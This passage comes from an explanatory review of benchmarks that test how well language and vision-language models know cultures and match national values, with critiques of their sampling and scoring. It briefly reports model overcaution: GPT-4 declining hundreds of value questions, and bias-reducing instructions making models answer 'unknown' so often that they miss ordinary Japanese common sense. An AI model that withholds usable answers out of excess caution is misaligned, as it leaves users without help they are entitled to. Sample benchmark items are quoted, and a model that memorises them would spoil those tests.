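Models scored highest on questions about North America and lowest on those about the Middle East, with a gap of 20 points in 2025. This comparison is shaky. The 2024 version had only 27 questions on North America, of which 20 were about the United States and seven about Canada. Its regional scores appear to be averages of country scores, so one Canadian question could move the North American score by 7 points. Random guessing should pass about 6% of questions on the Hard version, but it scored 21.8% for North America, which is the score it would get by passing two of the Canadian questions and three of the American ones.

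The averages over models also hide differences between them. In the 2025 version, Chiu and colleagues report that o1, one of the strongest models they tested, scored 57.9% for North America and 58.5% for the Middle East, so it did not show the gap. GPT-4o did show it in 2024, scoring 70.7% for North America and 54.2% for the Middle East.

Comparisons between regions with more questions are more reliable. In 2024, models averaged 52.3% on 106 questions about South Asia and 33.6% on 127 about the Middle East, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Models also scored higher on South Asia than on Western Europe (47.1%), so the cultural skew in these scores does not simply favor the West over other regions. Chiu and colleagues suggest that India is well represented both online and among the people AI companies hire to rate answers. They also found that models from Chinese and French companies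 did no better than other models on questions about their own regions.

But the kinds of questions differed by region. Writers chose their own topics, which let them include customs that a researcher abroad would not think of. Of the 35 questions that Chiu and colleagues mention from Italy, 15 were about food, while 19 of the 58 from South Africa were about religion. If models find religious customs harder than food, they will seem to know less about countries whose writers asked more about religion. How hard the writers worked to fool the verifier may also have varied by country. Asking the same questions about every country would avoid these problems but miss what is distinctive about each one.

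Writing everything in English has a similar trade-off. It keeps a model's weak Bengali from lowering its score on Bangladesh, but it may hide knowledge that the model has in another language. In the pilot, a Chinese model called Yi failed in English but succeeded in Chinese when asked how many tests learner drivers in China have to pass. That is a single example, and Uzor and colleagues found a different pattern for Igbo. Most models' answers about Igbo culture already lacked accuracy and detail in English, and neither got significantly worse in Igbo. The switch mainly hurt the quality of the language and how well it suited the situation. For a language with less text online than Chinese, an English test may therefore miss less knowledge than the Yi example suggests, though a model may do much worse when it has to use that knowledge in conversation.

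### Newer models

GPT-4o and o1 are both old by 2026, and newer scores on CulturalBench come mostly from smaller models. *C-Mining* (2026) describes a way to find culturally specific material and turn it into training data. Training on this data raised the small Qwen2.5-7B's score on the Hard version by 6.03 points, from 34.8% to 40.8% according to Wizwand's *Cultural Reasoning on CulturalBench-Hard (CB-H) (test)*, a web page that collects results. The larger Qwen3-32B gained less, from 44.6% to 47%, which was the highest score on the page. The page lists no flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show whether the strongest systems of 2026 score as well as people. The CulturalBench questions are also online, so a newer model could score well because it saw them in training.

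On a different benchmark, newer models still do much better on easy questions than on hard ones. *CultureForest* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 92% on its easy questions and 51% on its hard ones, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 92% and 56%. The questions differ from CulturalBench's, so these figures don't show how the models would score on it. But they make it less likely that stronger models have closed this gap. They are also a reason for caution when a company cites a high score on an easy multiple-choice test as evidence that its model knows the world's cultures.

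## CVQA and later image benchmarks

CulturalBench describes customs in words, but people also send chatbots photographs and ask what is in them. A model that can explain what a braai is may not recognise one in a picture. Researchers test this with visual question answering, in which a vision-language model answers questions about an image.

Most of these tests use English questions and photographs of Western scenes. The easiest way to make such a test multilingual is to translate the questions and keep the photographs. Suppose a photograph shows an American family carving a turkey, and the question is which holiday they are celebrating. A model that answers the Swahili version correctly can read Swahili and recognise Thanksgiving, but it might still fail to recognise a Kenyan wedding. Translating the question into thirty more languages would test the model's reading in those languages, but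 it would still only test whether the model recognises an American holiday.

In *CVQA* (2024), Romero, Lyu and colleagues raise this objection to earlier multilingual tests. For their benchmark, also called CVQA, they asked people familiar with each place to supply both the pictures and the questions.

### Recruiting with co-authorship

CVQA has 10,374 multiple-choice questions about 5,239 images, with each question in both English and a local language. The benchmark covers 30 countries and 31 languages in 39 country-language pairs. India has six pairs and Indonesia four, while Spanish appears in seven countries. Breton is the only local language for France, and Irish is the only one for Ireland.

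Romero and colleagues found contributors through their own networks of linguists and language-technology researchers. Contributors had to speak the language fluently and know the local culture. Anyone who supplied at least 100 validated questions, or managed several country-language pairs, could become a co-author of the paper.

This reward mostly appeals to people who want a scientific publication, and many of the co-authors work at universities or technology companies. But it also brought in speakers of Breton and Minangkabau, who would be hard to find through an online panel. Recruiting academics is less of a problem for a quiz than for an opinion poll, but it probably still affects which aspects of life in a country the pictures show.

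Of the 76 annotators, 36 had answered an anonymous questionnaire when the paper appeared. About 89% of these respondents had lived in the country for more than 16 years, most were between 18 and 30, and about a third were women. Romero and colleagues call these figures a rough picture of the whole group, since more than half had not answered.

CVQA had 76 annotators for 39 country-language pairs, or about two per pair. Another annotator from the same pair checked each question, so in many pairs two people may have checked each other's work. By contrast, a CulturalBench answer needed votes from four of five checkers. Two people can confirm the name of a rice cake, but they could easily share a mistaken belief about when the rest of the country eats it.

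Romero and colleagues urged contributors to use their own photographs, because a model's training data may include pictures from the web along with captions that reveal the answer. Contributors could also use sites with open licences, such as Wikimedia Commons and Flickr, because few people have their own photographs of a film star or a distant monument. The food category had the most personal photographs, and the public figures category had the fewest.

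### A Nigerian wedding

The instructions to contributors include a photograph of a ceremony in Nigeria, with two questions in Igbo and English. The first question is which ceremony the people are holding, and the options are a traditional marriage (the correct answer), a birthday, a chieftaincy ceremony and the new yam festival. The second is where people hold this ceremony, and the options are the home of the bride's father (the correct answer), the market, the home of the groom's father and the church.

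A question like this goes through the following steps:

1. A contributor chooses the photograph, blurs any private faces or text that would reveal the answer, and assigns it to one of ten categories, here "Tradition, Art, and History".
2. The contributor writes up to three questions in the local language and translates them into English. Each has one right answer and three plausible wrong ones.
3. A second annotator checks that the question is about the culture and that nobody could answer it without the picture.
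4. The model receives the photograph, the question and the four options. The researchers take the option to which it gives the highest probability as its answer.

The second question doesn't name the ceremony, so the model has to recognise it and then recall a custom. But two of the options mention a bride or groom, which reveals that the ceremony is a wedding. A model that recognised nothing in the photograph could use this clue and guess between the two families.

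A model biased toward Western weddings may wrongly choose the church. CVQA's score would not reveal that bias, because the church and the market count as equally wrong answers.

### Scores from 2024

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in local languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.9% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6% | 35.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0% | 31.9% |
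| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

These models are all old by 2026. The open-weight models LLaVA and InstructBLIP were also small, so the gap between their scores and GPT-4o's partly reflects size.

Guessing inflates the weaker models' scores. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. LLaVA's score of 49.6% in English would then mean that it could answer a third of the questions without guessing, and its 35.5% in the local languages would mean that it could answer 14%. For GPT-4o, the share would be about two-thirds.

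GPT-4o scored only 1.1 points lower in the local languages than in English, and Gemini scored slightly higher. LLaVA scored 14 points lower on the same photographs. On the Mongolian questions, it fell from 40% in English to 27.6% in Mongolian, which is close to guessing. A test given only in local languages would therefore have greatly understated what the smaller models knew about these cultures.

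Romero and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell a model where a picture comes from. One version of the prompt began with the location, such as "Nigeria", and the other gave only the question and options. Naming the country raised LLaVA's English score from 48.3% to 49.6% but lowered mBLIP-mT0's from 34.1% to 31.3%. They concluded that including the location made no significant difference.

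One likely reason is that the questions often indicated the country already. Some sample questions name the place, such as one about when people usually sell a certain rice cake in the Philippines, and a question in Mongolian gives a strong hint about the country. The models were also weak and may not have known enough about a country to use its name. In a later test with different questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro made better use of the country's name than downloadable models did.

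The multiple-choice format matters more. When Romero and colleagues hid the options from LLaVA and calculated which of the four answers it was most likely to write by itself, its score dropped from 49.6% to 30%. This method can favour short or common phrases, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole drop. Even so, hiding the options is closer to ordinary use, because people who ask a chatbot about a photograph don't usually supply four possible answers.

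LLaVA scored about a point lower on personal photographs than on web images, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scored about two points lower. Romero and colleagues suggest that web images may resemble these models' training data more closely. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether models had seen the web images before, because some other models showed no drop and the two kinds of image show different subjects.

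CVQA can't show whether models know more about the United States or Britain than about other countries, because it covers neither. As in CulturalBench, the kinds of questions also differ between countries. Romero and colleagues warn that contributors in some places asked for simple names while those elsewhere asked about deeper knowledge, which makes national scores hard to compare.

### Pictures from the web

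Two other benchmarks from 2024 take their cultural images from the web. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) introduced CulturalVQA, with questions written by people. *All Languages Matter* (Vayani, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALM-bench, with cultural questions drafted by GPT-4o and corrected by native speakers.

| | CVQA | CulturalVQA | ALM-bench |
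|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Personal photographs and open-licence sites | English-language web pages | Mostly open-licence web images |
| Annotators | 76 | 66 | Over 60 |
| Reward | Co-authorship for large contributions | $10 to $15 an hour | Volunteers |
| Countries | 30 | 11 | 73 |
| Languages | 31, and English | English | 100 |
| Questions | 10,374 | 2,378 | 22,763 |
| GPT-4o's score | 75.4% in English | 61.4% | 78.8% |

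The scores in the last row are not comparable, because CulturalVQA requires written answers and ALM-bench mixes written answers with multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The number of annotators is more revealing, since CulturalVQA had an average of six per country, while ALM-bench had fewer annotators than languages, with one person working on Czech, Slovak and Polish.

Awal and colleagues first had GPT-4 write questions for 12 countries from web pictures and their descriptions. GPT-4 then scored above 90% on the questions for countries such as India, Germany and Poland, and answering them required only a rough look at the picture. So the team hired people to write questions that would be easy for someone from the writer's culture and hard for an outsider.

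Awal and colleagues looked for these people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but it had almost no active workers outside the United States, Canada, India and Brazil. They tried eight other countries, including Japan, France and Indonesia, and found almost nobody willing. They then turned to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Annotators had to be natives of the country or have lived there for at least 18 years. Awal and colleagues don't know the annotators' ages or genders.

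Although the annotators were better, the choice of pictures limited what they could ask. The pictures came from English-language web pages that software had linked to statements about particular cultures. Software also removed small images, banners, logos and pictures that didn't match the statements. The annotators rejected 20% of the pictures they saw. Awal and colleagues acknowledge that this source favours popular subjects from well-represented cultures. For example, the test can't include a Rwandan custom that nobody has described in English online, even though models are probably least likely to know such customs.

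For ALM-bench, GPT-4o drafted six English questions about each cultural image and translated them. Vayani and colleagues report that native speakers spent more than 800 hours checking the results, rejecting about 11% of the images and correcting the text. If the total was close to 800 hours, they had about two minutes per question, which is enough to correct grammar or remove an obvious mistake but leaves little time to think of a question GPT-4o would not have asked.

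GPT-4o also graded the answers and had the highest score of the 16 models. Vayani and colleagues checked the grading of multiple-choice and true-or-false answers with a Llama model and got consistent results. That check doesn't remove the advantage a model has in answering questions it wrote, and Awal and colleagues' abandoned first version suggests this advantage can be large. GPT-4o's lead of 27 points over the best downloadable model may therefore be inflated, though it also led in CVQA and CulturalVQA, where people wrote the questions.

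For about a quarter of its questions, ALM-bench uses the method that Romero and colleagues criticised, translating questions about general scenes from an existing English benchmark into 99 languages. These 6,000 questions do little to test cultural breadth, but they help to separate the effects of language from those of culture because every language has the same questions about the same pictures.

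GPT-4o scored 80.3% on the cultural questions and 78.8% overall, so the translated questions seem to have lowered its average. The translated questions all require written answers, which are generally harder for models, but the result still suggests that cultural content is not the main reason for GPT-4o's low scores in some languages. It scored 88.4% in English and 50.8% in Amharic, and that gap doesn't measure how much weaker its knowledge of Ethiopia is.

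Language errors can be scored as gaps in cultural knowledge. When asked in Sinhala which kind of group plays two traditional drums, GPT-4o gave the right name, Hewisi, and connected it with Buddhist festivals, but it lost the point because it wrote the answer incorrectly in Sinhala. It made a cultural mistake in another case, when it identified decorations for Mela Chiraghan, a Sufi festival of lights, as decorations for Eid Milad un Nabi, which looks similar.

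Downloadable models from 2025 still did much worse outside English. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) tested several on 39 of ALM-bench's languages. Its own model, CulturalPangea, scored 75.9% in English and 63.5% in the multilingual test, compared with 71.5% and 59.9% for the earlier Pangea-7B. CulturalPangea scored 31.3% in Amharic.

### When people disagree about the answer

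GPT-4o's scores on CulturalVQA ranged from 43% for Nigeria to 76% for Brazil, with 67% for the United States and 72% for Canada. The scores appear clearly skewed against African countries, but Awal and colleagues also estimated how well people from each country would do. For questions with at least three human answers, they graded each answer against the others, using the same software that graded the models.

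| Country | GPT-4o | People from the country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 43% | 62% | 18 points |
| Rwanda | 46% | 56% | 10 points |
| Iran | 57% | Over 80% | Over 22 points |

Of these three countries, GPT-4o scores lowest on Nigeria, but the gap between the model and local people is widest for Iran. Rwanda's score is almost as low as Nigeria's, but Rwandans often disagree with each other, so the low score is weaker evidence of skew. The human figures cover only 1,455 of the 2,378 questions, so the gaps are approximate, but they are still a better guide to skew than GPT-4o's scores alone.

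A model can lose points on some questions because they have no single national answer. When asked for the local name of an instrument that people were beating, Nigerians answered *Ìlù* (a type of drum in Yoruba culture), *Igba* (a type of drum in Igbo culture) and "drums". Rwandans named three places when asked where a certain crop grows most. Awal and colleagues acknowledge that using a country to stand for a culture may be particularly inaccurate in Nigeria and Rwanda.

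Western countries had smaller gaps, under 7 points for the United States and Canada, so the skew remains even after accounting for human scores. Brazil's gap was only about 2 points. Awal and colleagues suspect this is because many Brazilian questions need only a rough look at the picture.

Some of the national scores also rest on very few questions. All of Germany's scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that it had only 39 questions. GPT-4o's 61.5% for Germany would then have a margin of error of about 15 points, wide enough to include both Nigeria's human score and Brazil's model score. The grading adds more noise, because the software's grades matched those of human judges on only 79% of GPT-4o's answers.

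### Mostly tests of recognition

CVQA, CulturalVQA and ALM-bench test cultural knowledge, not values. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) argues that image benchmarks in general test whether models recognise objects, places and practices but leave out how culture shapes what people think and how they treat each other.

Some questions require more than naming things. Awal and colleagues had GPT-4 sort CulturalVQA's questions by topic. Among those on traditions and rituals, GPT-4o correctly answered 82% to 87% of the questions about celebrations, but only 57% to 59% of those about beliefs and customs. In one example, it treated coral beads as jewellery and missed that they symbolise royalty in Nigeria. Knowing this symbolism is closer to understanding Nigerian values than knowing what the beads are called, but the question still tests knowledge and has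 a gold answer.

The newer *VULCA-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models interpret artworks. It pairs artworks from eight cultural traditions with expert critiques, 7,410 pairs in all, and covers five levels of understanding, from what the picture shows to the philosophy behind its style. In pilot tests, models did worse at the higher levels. The critiques show how specialists read a tradition, and most people who grew up with it may read it differently.

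### Models as judges of American and Chinese pictures

Developers often use one model to rate another's output because this is cheaper than hiring people. The ratings can determine a model's rank or serve as training data, so the rating model's cultural preferences may spread to other systems. In *Jury Duty* (2026), Lee, Sharma and colleagues tested such judge models on pictures about which Americans and Chinese people are likely to disagree. For example, convenience store meals may suggest low quality to Americans but fresh, dependable food to people in mainland China.

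Their test is the closest of these to a test of values, because its main question has no gold answer. Raters score how appealing or fitting something is from 1 to 5. They judge food, clothes and buildings, so their scores reflect what they find desirable more than what they consider right.

Lee and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro Image to generate 626 pictures, half with American content and half with Chinese, matched in pairs such as a celebratory meal from each country. Real photographs differ in lighting and composition, which can affect how much people like them. Generating the pictures kept these features similar within each pair, but it meant that raters judged AI-generated depictions of things like a Chinese meal instead of photographs of real ones.

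The test was repeated with 60 real photographs as a check. The two groups of people disagreed about these about as much as before, and the models' pattern of errors was weaker but usually went in the same direction. Sixty photographs are too few to show how large the effect is in real photographs.

Five Americans and five people from mainland China, all aged 24 to 30, rated the pictures for $20 an hour. Lee and colleagues recruited them through social media groups connected with universities. Each rater identified with the culture in question, was fluent in the necessary languages, and spent at least ten hours a week on that country's social media.

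The American and Chinese raters each agreed well within their own group, but the two groups' ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.12). Both groups recognised which culture the pictures came from, but they disagreed about how good the things in them were. On average, each group rated its own culture's pictures higher, by 2.2 points for the Americans and 0.85 for the Chinese.

Five people of similar age and background may agree with each other much more than people in their country generally do. The writers also chose questions they expected the two cultures to answer differently, so the correlation doesn't measure how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. Lee and colleagues say that "American" and "mainland Chinese" are labels for their two groups of raters, not claims about whole nations.

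They then had six models, three American and three Chinese, rate the same pictures. The table gives the average distance between the models' ratings and each group's.

| Pictures | Distance from the American raters | Distance from the Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The models' ratings are slightly closer to those of American raters on American pictures, and much closer to those of Chinese raters on Chinese pictures. Much of this comes from the models' tendency to give high ratings. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2, depending on the model. If American raters give a Chinese picture a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 4, a model that gives every picture a 4 will match the Chinese raters exactly, even if it has no preference for Chinese culture.

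Lee and colleagues accept that the models' generous ratings explain part of the result, but argue that a real leaning remains. When they told the models to answer as a typical American, the models' ratings moved closer to the Americans'. On the Chinese pictures, though, five of the six models stayed closer to the Chinese raters. The instruction only partly removed the generosity, so generosity could still explain the remaining leaning. On pictures that the Americans had rated 2 or less, even the most effective version of the instruction got the models to rate that low only 22% to 27% of the time.

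Showing the models examples didn't help either. Before each question, Lee and colleagues gave them five pictures with human ratings, one for each point on the scale. The models then gave more 5s but no more 1s and 2s, and their ratings of Chinese pictures moved slightly further from the American raters' scores. This happened even when Americans had rated the examples. The models may have learned from the examples that high ratings were acceptable, without learning what Americans dislike.

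A company's location made little difference. Chinese models were closer to the Chinese raters than American models were, but only by about 0.1 points on the five-point scale. Both kinds of model leaned the same way on Chinese pictures, as one would expect if both tended to rate generously.

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of raters separately. If American raters give a meal a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 4, the combined average is 3. A judge that gives it a 3 would get a perfect score, although it matches neither group's rating.

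## KorNAT and other datasets built within one country

*Jury Duty* used five young raters to represent mainland China. For *KorNAT* (2024), Lee, Kim and colleagues surveyed 6,174 South Koreans to test how well language models match the country. KorNAT has 4,000 questions about social values and 6,000 about knowledge taught in Korean schools. Most locally built datasets test only knowledge and rely on a few annotators, so KorNAT is unusual in measuring one country's values with a large sample.

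### Value questions from the news

Lee, Kim and colleagues wanted questions about what South Koreans were arguing about at the time. They collected 1,644 keywords, such as "newlyweds", "stalking" and "national pension", mostly from lists of the words that 54 Korean news companies used most often between August 2022 and July 2023. For each keyword they found about eight news articles, and GPT-3.5 Turbo drafted questions from them. Then 34 Korean graduates edited the drafts, and seven of the most careful among them checked the questions again.

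One question is whether the government should regulate deposits to protect *jeonse*, a Korean system in which tenants pay a large deposit instead of monthly rent. Another is whether a court should shorten a drunk driver's sentence because he is ill. A foreign researcher would probably not have thought of the first question, and the World Values Survey has nothing like it.

Many of the published examples ask for opinions on current policy more than lasting values, and at least one is partly a question of fact. It asks whether the national pension fund lost money in 2022 because of reckless investments. A model could share most Koreans' values and still disagree with them about this because it has more or less information about the fund than they do.

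The editors also had to phrase every question positively, so there are no reversed questions to reveal a habit of agreeing.

### Who answered, and how much each answer counts

The survey ran on a Korean online platform in December 2023. Lee, Kim and colleagues divided participants into ten groups by age and gender and collected about 22 answers to each question from each group, or 219 per question. They call this stratification, but the participants were volunteers, so the sample is closer to a quota sample than to a probability sample. The number of people who answered each question is also smaller than the total number of participants. The World Values Survey, by contrast, aimed to give the same questionnaire to 1,200 Koreans.

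The team did more than most to catch careless answers. About one question in ten was a trap. For example, the team asked participants whether they remembered what they were doing at 13:11 on 15 February 2015, and told them to choose "strongly disagree" if they didn't. Another tenth of the questions were rewordings of a single question about university entrance exams. The team discarded all answers from participants who failed a trap or contradicted themselves too often.

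Even so, they were "unable to recruit participants who accurately reflected the socio-demographic distribution" of the country. People aged 60 and over made up 11% of the sample but 20% of the population in the figures the researchers used. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each answer by several weights. The weights for age and gender, education, region and income are based on a group's share of the population relative to its share of the sample. Another weight corrects for how many people in an age and gender group answered the question.

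Some of these weights are very large. An answer from someone earning over 100 million won a year (roughly $75,000) has an income weight of 19.40, compared with 0.44 for someone earning under 30 million. If the two people are otherwise alike, the richer person's answer counts 44 times as much. Only 58 participants earned over 100 million won, or about two per question. If only income weights were applied, those two would account for about 18% of the result.

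Lee, Kim and colleagues give an average margin of error of 5.5 percentage points, which assumes a random sample with equal weights. For unequal weights, a standard approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. With the income weights alone, 219 answers have an effective sample size of about 45, and the margin grows to about 12 points.

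The weights are also questionable. In the population figures, 17.8% of Koreans are above 100 million won, which looks more like a share of households than of individuals. People who had only finished elementary school have a weight of 22.74, although the team's population table implies a weight of about 4.

These problems matter a great deal to anyone who quotes KorNAT for what Koreans think about a single issue, but much less for a model's average over 4,000 questions, where random errors largely cancel out. Google's PaLM 2 scored 0.531 on one measure before any weighting and 0.532 after all of it. But weighting, like quotas, can't remove all the bias from relying on volunteers.

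### Scoring against divided opinion

Participants and models choose from five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A model's score for a question is the share of people who chose the same option, and its final score is the average over all the questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues also calculate two variants:

- The merged score combines "agree" with "strongly agree", and "disagree" with "strongly disagree".
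- The neutral-adjusted score keeps all five options if more than half of people are on one side. If neither side has a majority, "neutral" scores 1 and every other answer scores 0.

In an invented example, the shares for question 1, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", are 10%, 20%, 15%, 35% and 20%. For question 2 they are 15%, 25%, 15%, 30% and 15%.

| | Question 1, "agree" | Question 1, "neutral" | Question 2, "agree" | Question 2, "neutral" |
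|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic score | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Merged score | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Neutral-adjusted score | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |

The neutral-adjusted score treats a divided country as if it were neutral. On question 2, 85% of people took a side, yet a model gets credit only if it takes neither side. This may be a sensible rule for a chatbot that should stay out of disputes, but it doesn't measure how close the chatbot's opinions are to anyone's.

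KorNAT's basic score favors a model that always gives the most common Korean answer, whereas Durmus and colleagues gave the best score on GlobalOpinionQA to a model whose answers were spread in the same way as a country's. On question 1, a model whose answers were spread like Koreans' would average only 0.235 in KorNAT, while one that always answered "agree" would get 0.35. Because Koreans disagree with one another, even a model that gave the most common answer to every question would score only 0.450, or 0.626 on the merged score.

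### How seven models did

| | Basic score | Merged score | Neutral-adjusted score | School knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible | 0.450 | 0.626 | 0.625 | 100% |
| Always "neutral" | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.388 | |
| PaLM 2 | 0.331 | 0.532 | 0.302 | 66.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.303 | 0.513 | 0.312 | 63.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.260 | 0.448 | 0.300 | 38.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.290 | 0.435 | 0.315 | 32.0% |
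| Claude 1 | 0.286 | 0.407 | 0.321 | 33.5% |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.414 | 70.7% |
| Llama 2 | 0.252 | 0.315 | 0.370 | 32.2% |

Naver, a Korean company that also employs one of KorNAT's authors, trained HyperCLOVA X on a large amount of Korean text. The model scored highest on knowledge of Korea but came second to last on the first two value scores, mainly because it avoided taking sides. It came first on the neutral-adjusted score, where it was the only model to beat one that always answers "neutral". How well it matches Koreans' values compared with other models therefore depends on whether a chatbot should have opinions on disputed subjects.

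The table lacks a baseline for a model that always says "agree". Given the positive phrasing, such a model might score quite well, which would make PaLM 2's lead less impressive. GPT-4 declined to answer an average of 557 of the 4,000 value questions. The team left out these refusals, so GPT-4's scores cover only the questions it answered.

To check whether the scores matched people's preferences, Lee, Kim and colleagues showed 107 Koreans pairs of answers from PaLM 2 and Llama 2, each with a reason. Most participants preferred PaLM 2's answer on 94 of 100 questions. But in the example pair they published, both answers are "agree" and only the reasons differ, so people may have preferred PaLM 2 partly because it argued better or wrote better Korean.

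Telling the models to answer as a Korean gave mixed results. GPT-4's merged score rose from 0.448 to 0.528 with this instruction, but only to 0.455 when told to answer as an American, so the Korean instruction seems to have drawn on something specific to Korea. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost as much from the American instruction (0.051) as from the Korean one (0.068). Claude 1 did worse with both. The published figures for HyperCLOVA X and Gemini Pro are almost identical to the third decimal place, which suggests a copying error.

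The low scores for school knowledge partly reflect the format. In the published examples, one of the four options is always some form of "I don't know", and another is often true but doesn't answer the question. All the models tested are old by 2026. The survey is ageing too, and Lee, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset about Korea in 2023 needs regular updates.

### Eleven provinces of Indonesia

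KorNAT treats South Korea as one population, although its survey found that people in their twenties and people over 60 often answered differently. Indonesia has more than 1,300 recognised ethnic groups, so a single national answer would hide much more variation. For *IndoCulture*, Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024) hired two people from each of eleven provinces to write questions about their own province. All 22 writers had lived in their province for at least ten years and were aged 21 to 35, and 19 had a university degree.

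Each question opens with a sentence and offers three ways to continue it. In one from North Sumatra, two colleagues have mothers with the same clan name, and the right continuation is that they cannot marry. The wrong options had to be plausible, and ideally right elsewhere in Indonesia. The writers produced 3,162 questions. Each writer then answered the questions written by the other writer from the same province, and the team dropped any that the second writer got wrong. After further editing, 2,429 questions remained.

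People's reported score of 100% therefore results from the method. The best model, GPT-4, scored 69.1% when the prompt named no place, 71.8% when it named Indonesia and 75.9% when it named the province. The gain is clearer than the one Romero and colleagues found from naming the country in CVQA, perhaps because a question in Indonesian already reveals the country but not the province.

On questions specific to one province, GPT-4 scored 89.4% for Bali and 81.7% for West Java, but only 63.7% for West Sumatra and 63.4% for East Java. The 26-point gap between Bali and East Java is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Koto and colleagues suggest that more has been written about Bali because of tourism and about West Java because it is close to the capital. But two people wrote the questions for each province, so some of the gap may come from how hard each pair made them.

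Because of this variation, global datasets that use one place to represent a country can mislead. BLEnD, which uses a shared list of questions, takes its regional Indonesian data from West Java. GPT-4 scored about 9 points higher for West Java than its average across the eleven provinces, so a test based on West Java would probably overstate the model's knowledge of Indonesia.

IndoCulture covers only 11 of Indonesia's 38 provinces (counting Papua, now divided into six, as one), and Koto and colleagues call it "relatively small, to cover all the provinces". It also mostly tests knowledge. Two annotators sorted 200 of the questions and linked 42.5% to objects such as clothes and tools, 37.5% to norms, and only 10.5% to values and beliefs.

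### Bias and common sense in Japan

A dataset built within one country can also show the local effects of trying to fix a problem that models have everywhere. In *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) asked whether making a model less prejudiced also makes it worse at Japanese common sense. Their test, SOBACO, uses pairs of questions that differ in one sentence.

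In one pair, Sato and Suzuki went to the same high school, and the model has to choose who has the higher status from the options Sato, Suzuki and "unknown". The bias version adds that Sato stopped studying after high school while Suzuki graduated from a prestigious university. The right answer is "unknown", because a degree doesn't prove status. The culture version instead adds that Suzuki bows deeply when Sato enters the meeting room, and the right answer is Sato.

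The researchers wrote the questions themselves, using news articles, government surveys and websites about Japanese culture. Four crowdworkers in Japan checked them, and the researchers kept a question if three agreed that it showed a stereotype or plausible common sense. This left 66 pairs, which the team expanded to 11,952 questions by changing names, wording and the order of the options.

Yamamoto and colleagues then gave ten models instructions meant to reduce bias. When the instructions worked, accuracy on the culture questions usually fell, by up to 75% of its original value. Scores on a test of general common sense, with questions such as which city is the capital of the United States, hardly changed. Training one model on examples of unbiased answers had a similar effect.

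The models probably kept their knowledge of Japan, since an instruction doesn't change a model's training. A model that becomes more cautious will answer "unknown" more often, which is always right in the bias questions but rarely right in the culture questions, so it will look both less biased and more ignorant. A Japanese user still gets worse advice from a chatbot that ignores a deep bow, whatever the reason.

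SOBACO relies on four people's judgments about what is stereotype and what is common sense. Yamamoto and colleagues admit that if the group of checkers is unbalanced, "biased statements can be regarded as plausible as cultural commonsense". If all four shared a prejudice, a model could lose points for answers that don't reflect it.

### Ordinary Indians or Indian experts

Two Indian projects involved almost the same number of people but chose them in very different ways. For *DOSA*, Seth, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) asked 260 people to name things that matter in the culture of their state, such as dishes, crafts, rituals and landmarks. They first ran a survey through Karya, a company that offers digital work to economically disadvantaged Indians. They then paired new participants from the same state for a guessing game. One player gave up to five clues to an item from the survey, and the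 other had two guesses to name it.

The game recorded how people in a state describe something to each other, which can differ from how an encyclopaedia describes it to strangers. Seth and colleagues mention that Wikipedia likens the dosa, a crisp savoury dish from southern India, to a crepe, which people there would not do. The final dataset has 615 items. When four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, tried to name the items from the clues, their success varied considerably from state to state.

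The project still missed many of the people it set out to reach. The survey required 12 years of schooling and a working knowledge of English, and the team found players for the game through two educational institutes and friends of friends. The project also planned to cover 19 states but couldn't collect data from Madhya Pradesh.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test written by 261 experts, including a Telugu film actor, a chess grandmaster and a professor who specialises in the temples of Odisha. They wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each question, they listed what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each item. A model grades each answer against this list, and the score is the share of the available points that the answer receives.

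These experts can ask much harder questions than a guessing game produces, and a model can't choose its answer from a list. But the questions reflect what distinguished Indians think a model should know, and a farmer in Odisha may care little about temple architecture. OpenAI reports that its models have improved considerably on the test but could still do much better.

### Local relevance or comparable scores

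| | Who wrote the items | Who supplied or checked the answers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| KorNAT, values | GPT-3.5 Turbo, edited by Korean graduates | 6,174 online volunteers | 4,000 questions |
| IndoCulture | 22 residents of eleven provinces | The other writer from the province | 2,429 questions |
| SOBACO | The researchers | Four crowdworkers | 66 pairs |
| DOSA | Survey participants and players | Players from the same state | 615 items |
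| IndQA | 261 experts | Other experts | 2,278 questions |

The case for building a dataset locally is strongest where a global questionnaire has no equivalent question. A questionnaire for sixty countries will leave out *jeonse* and clan names, because most respondents would have nothing to say about them. Translating local questions for use elsewhere also loses information. When Koto and colleagues used software to translate IndoCulture into English, it translated *pupuik*, a musical instrument from West Sumatra, as "fertiliser". On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4 scored 77% in Indonesian, 68% in the machine translation and 72% after people had corrected the translation.

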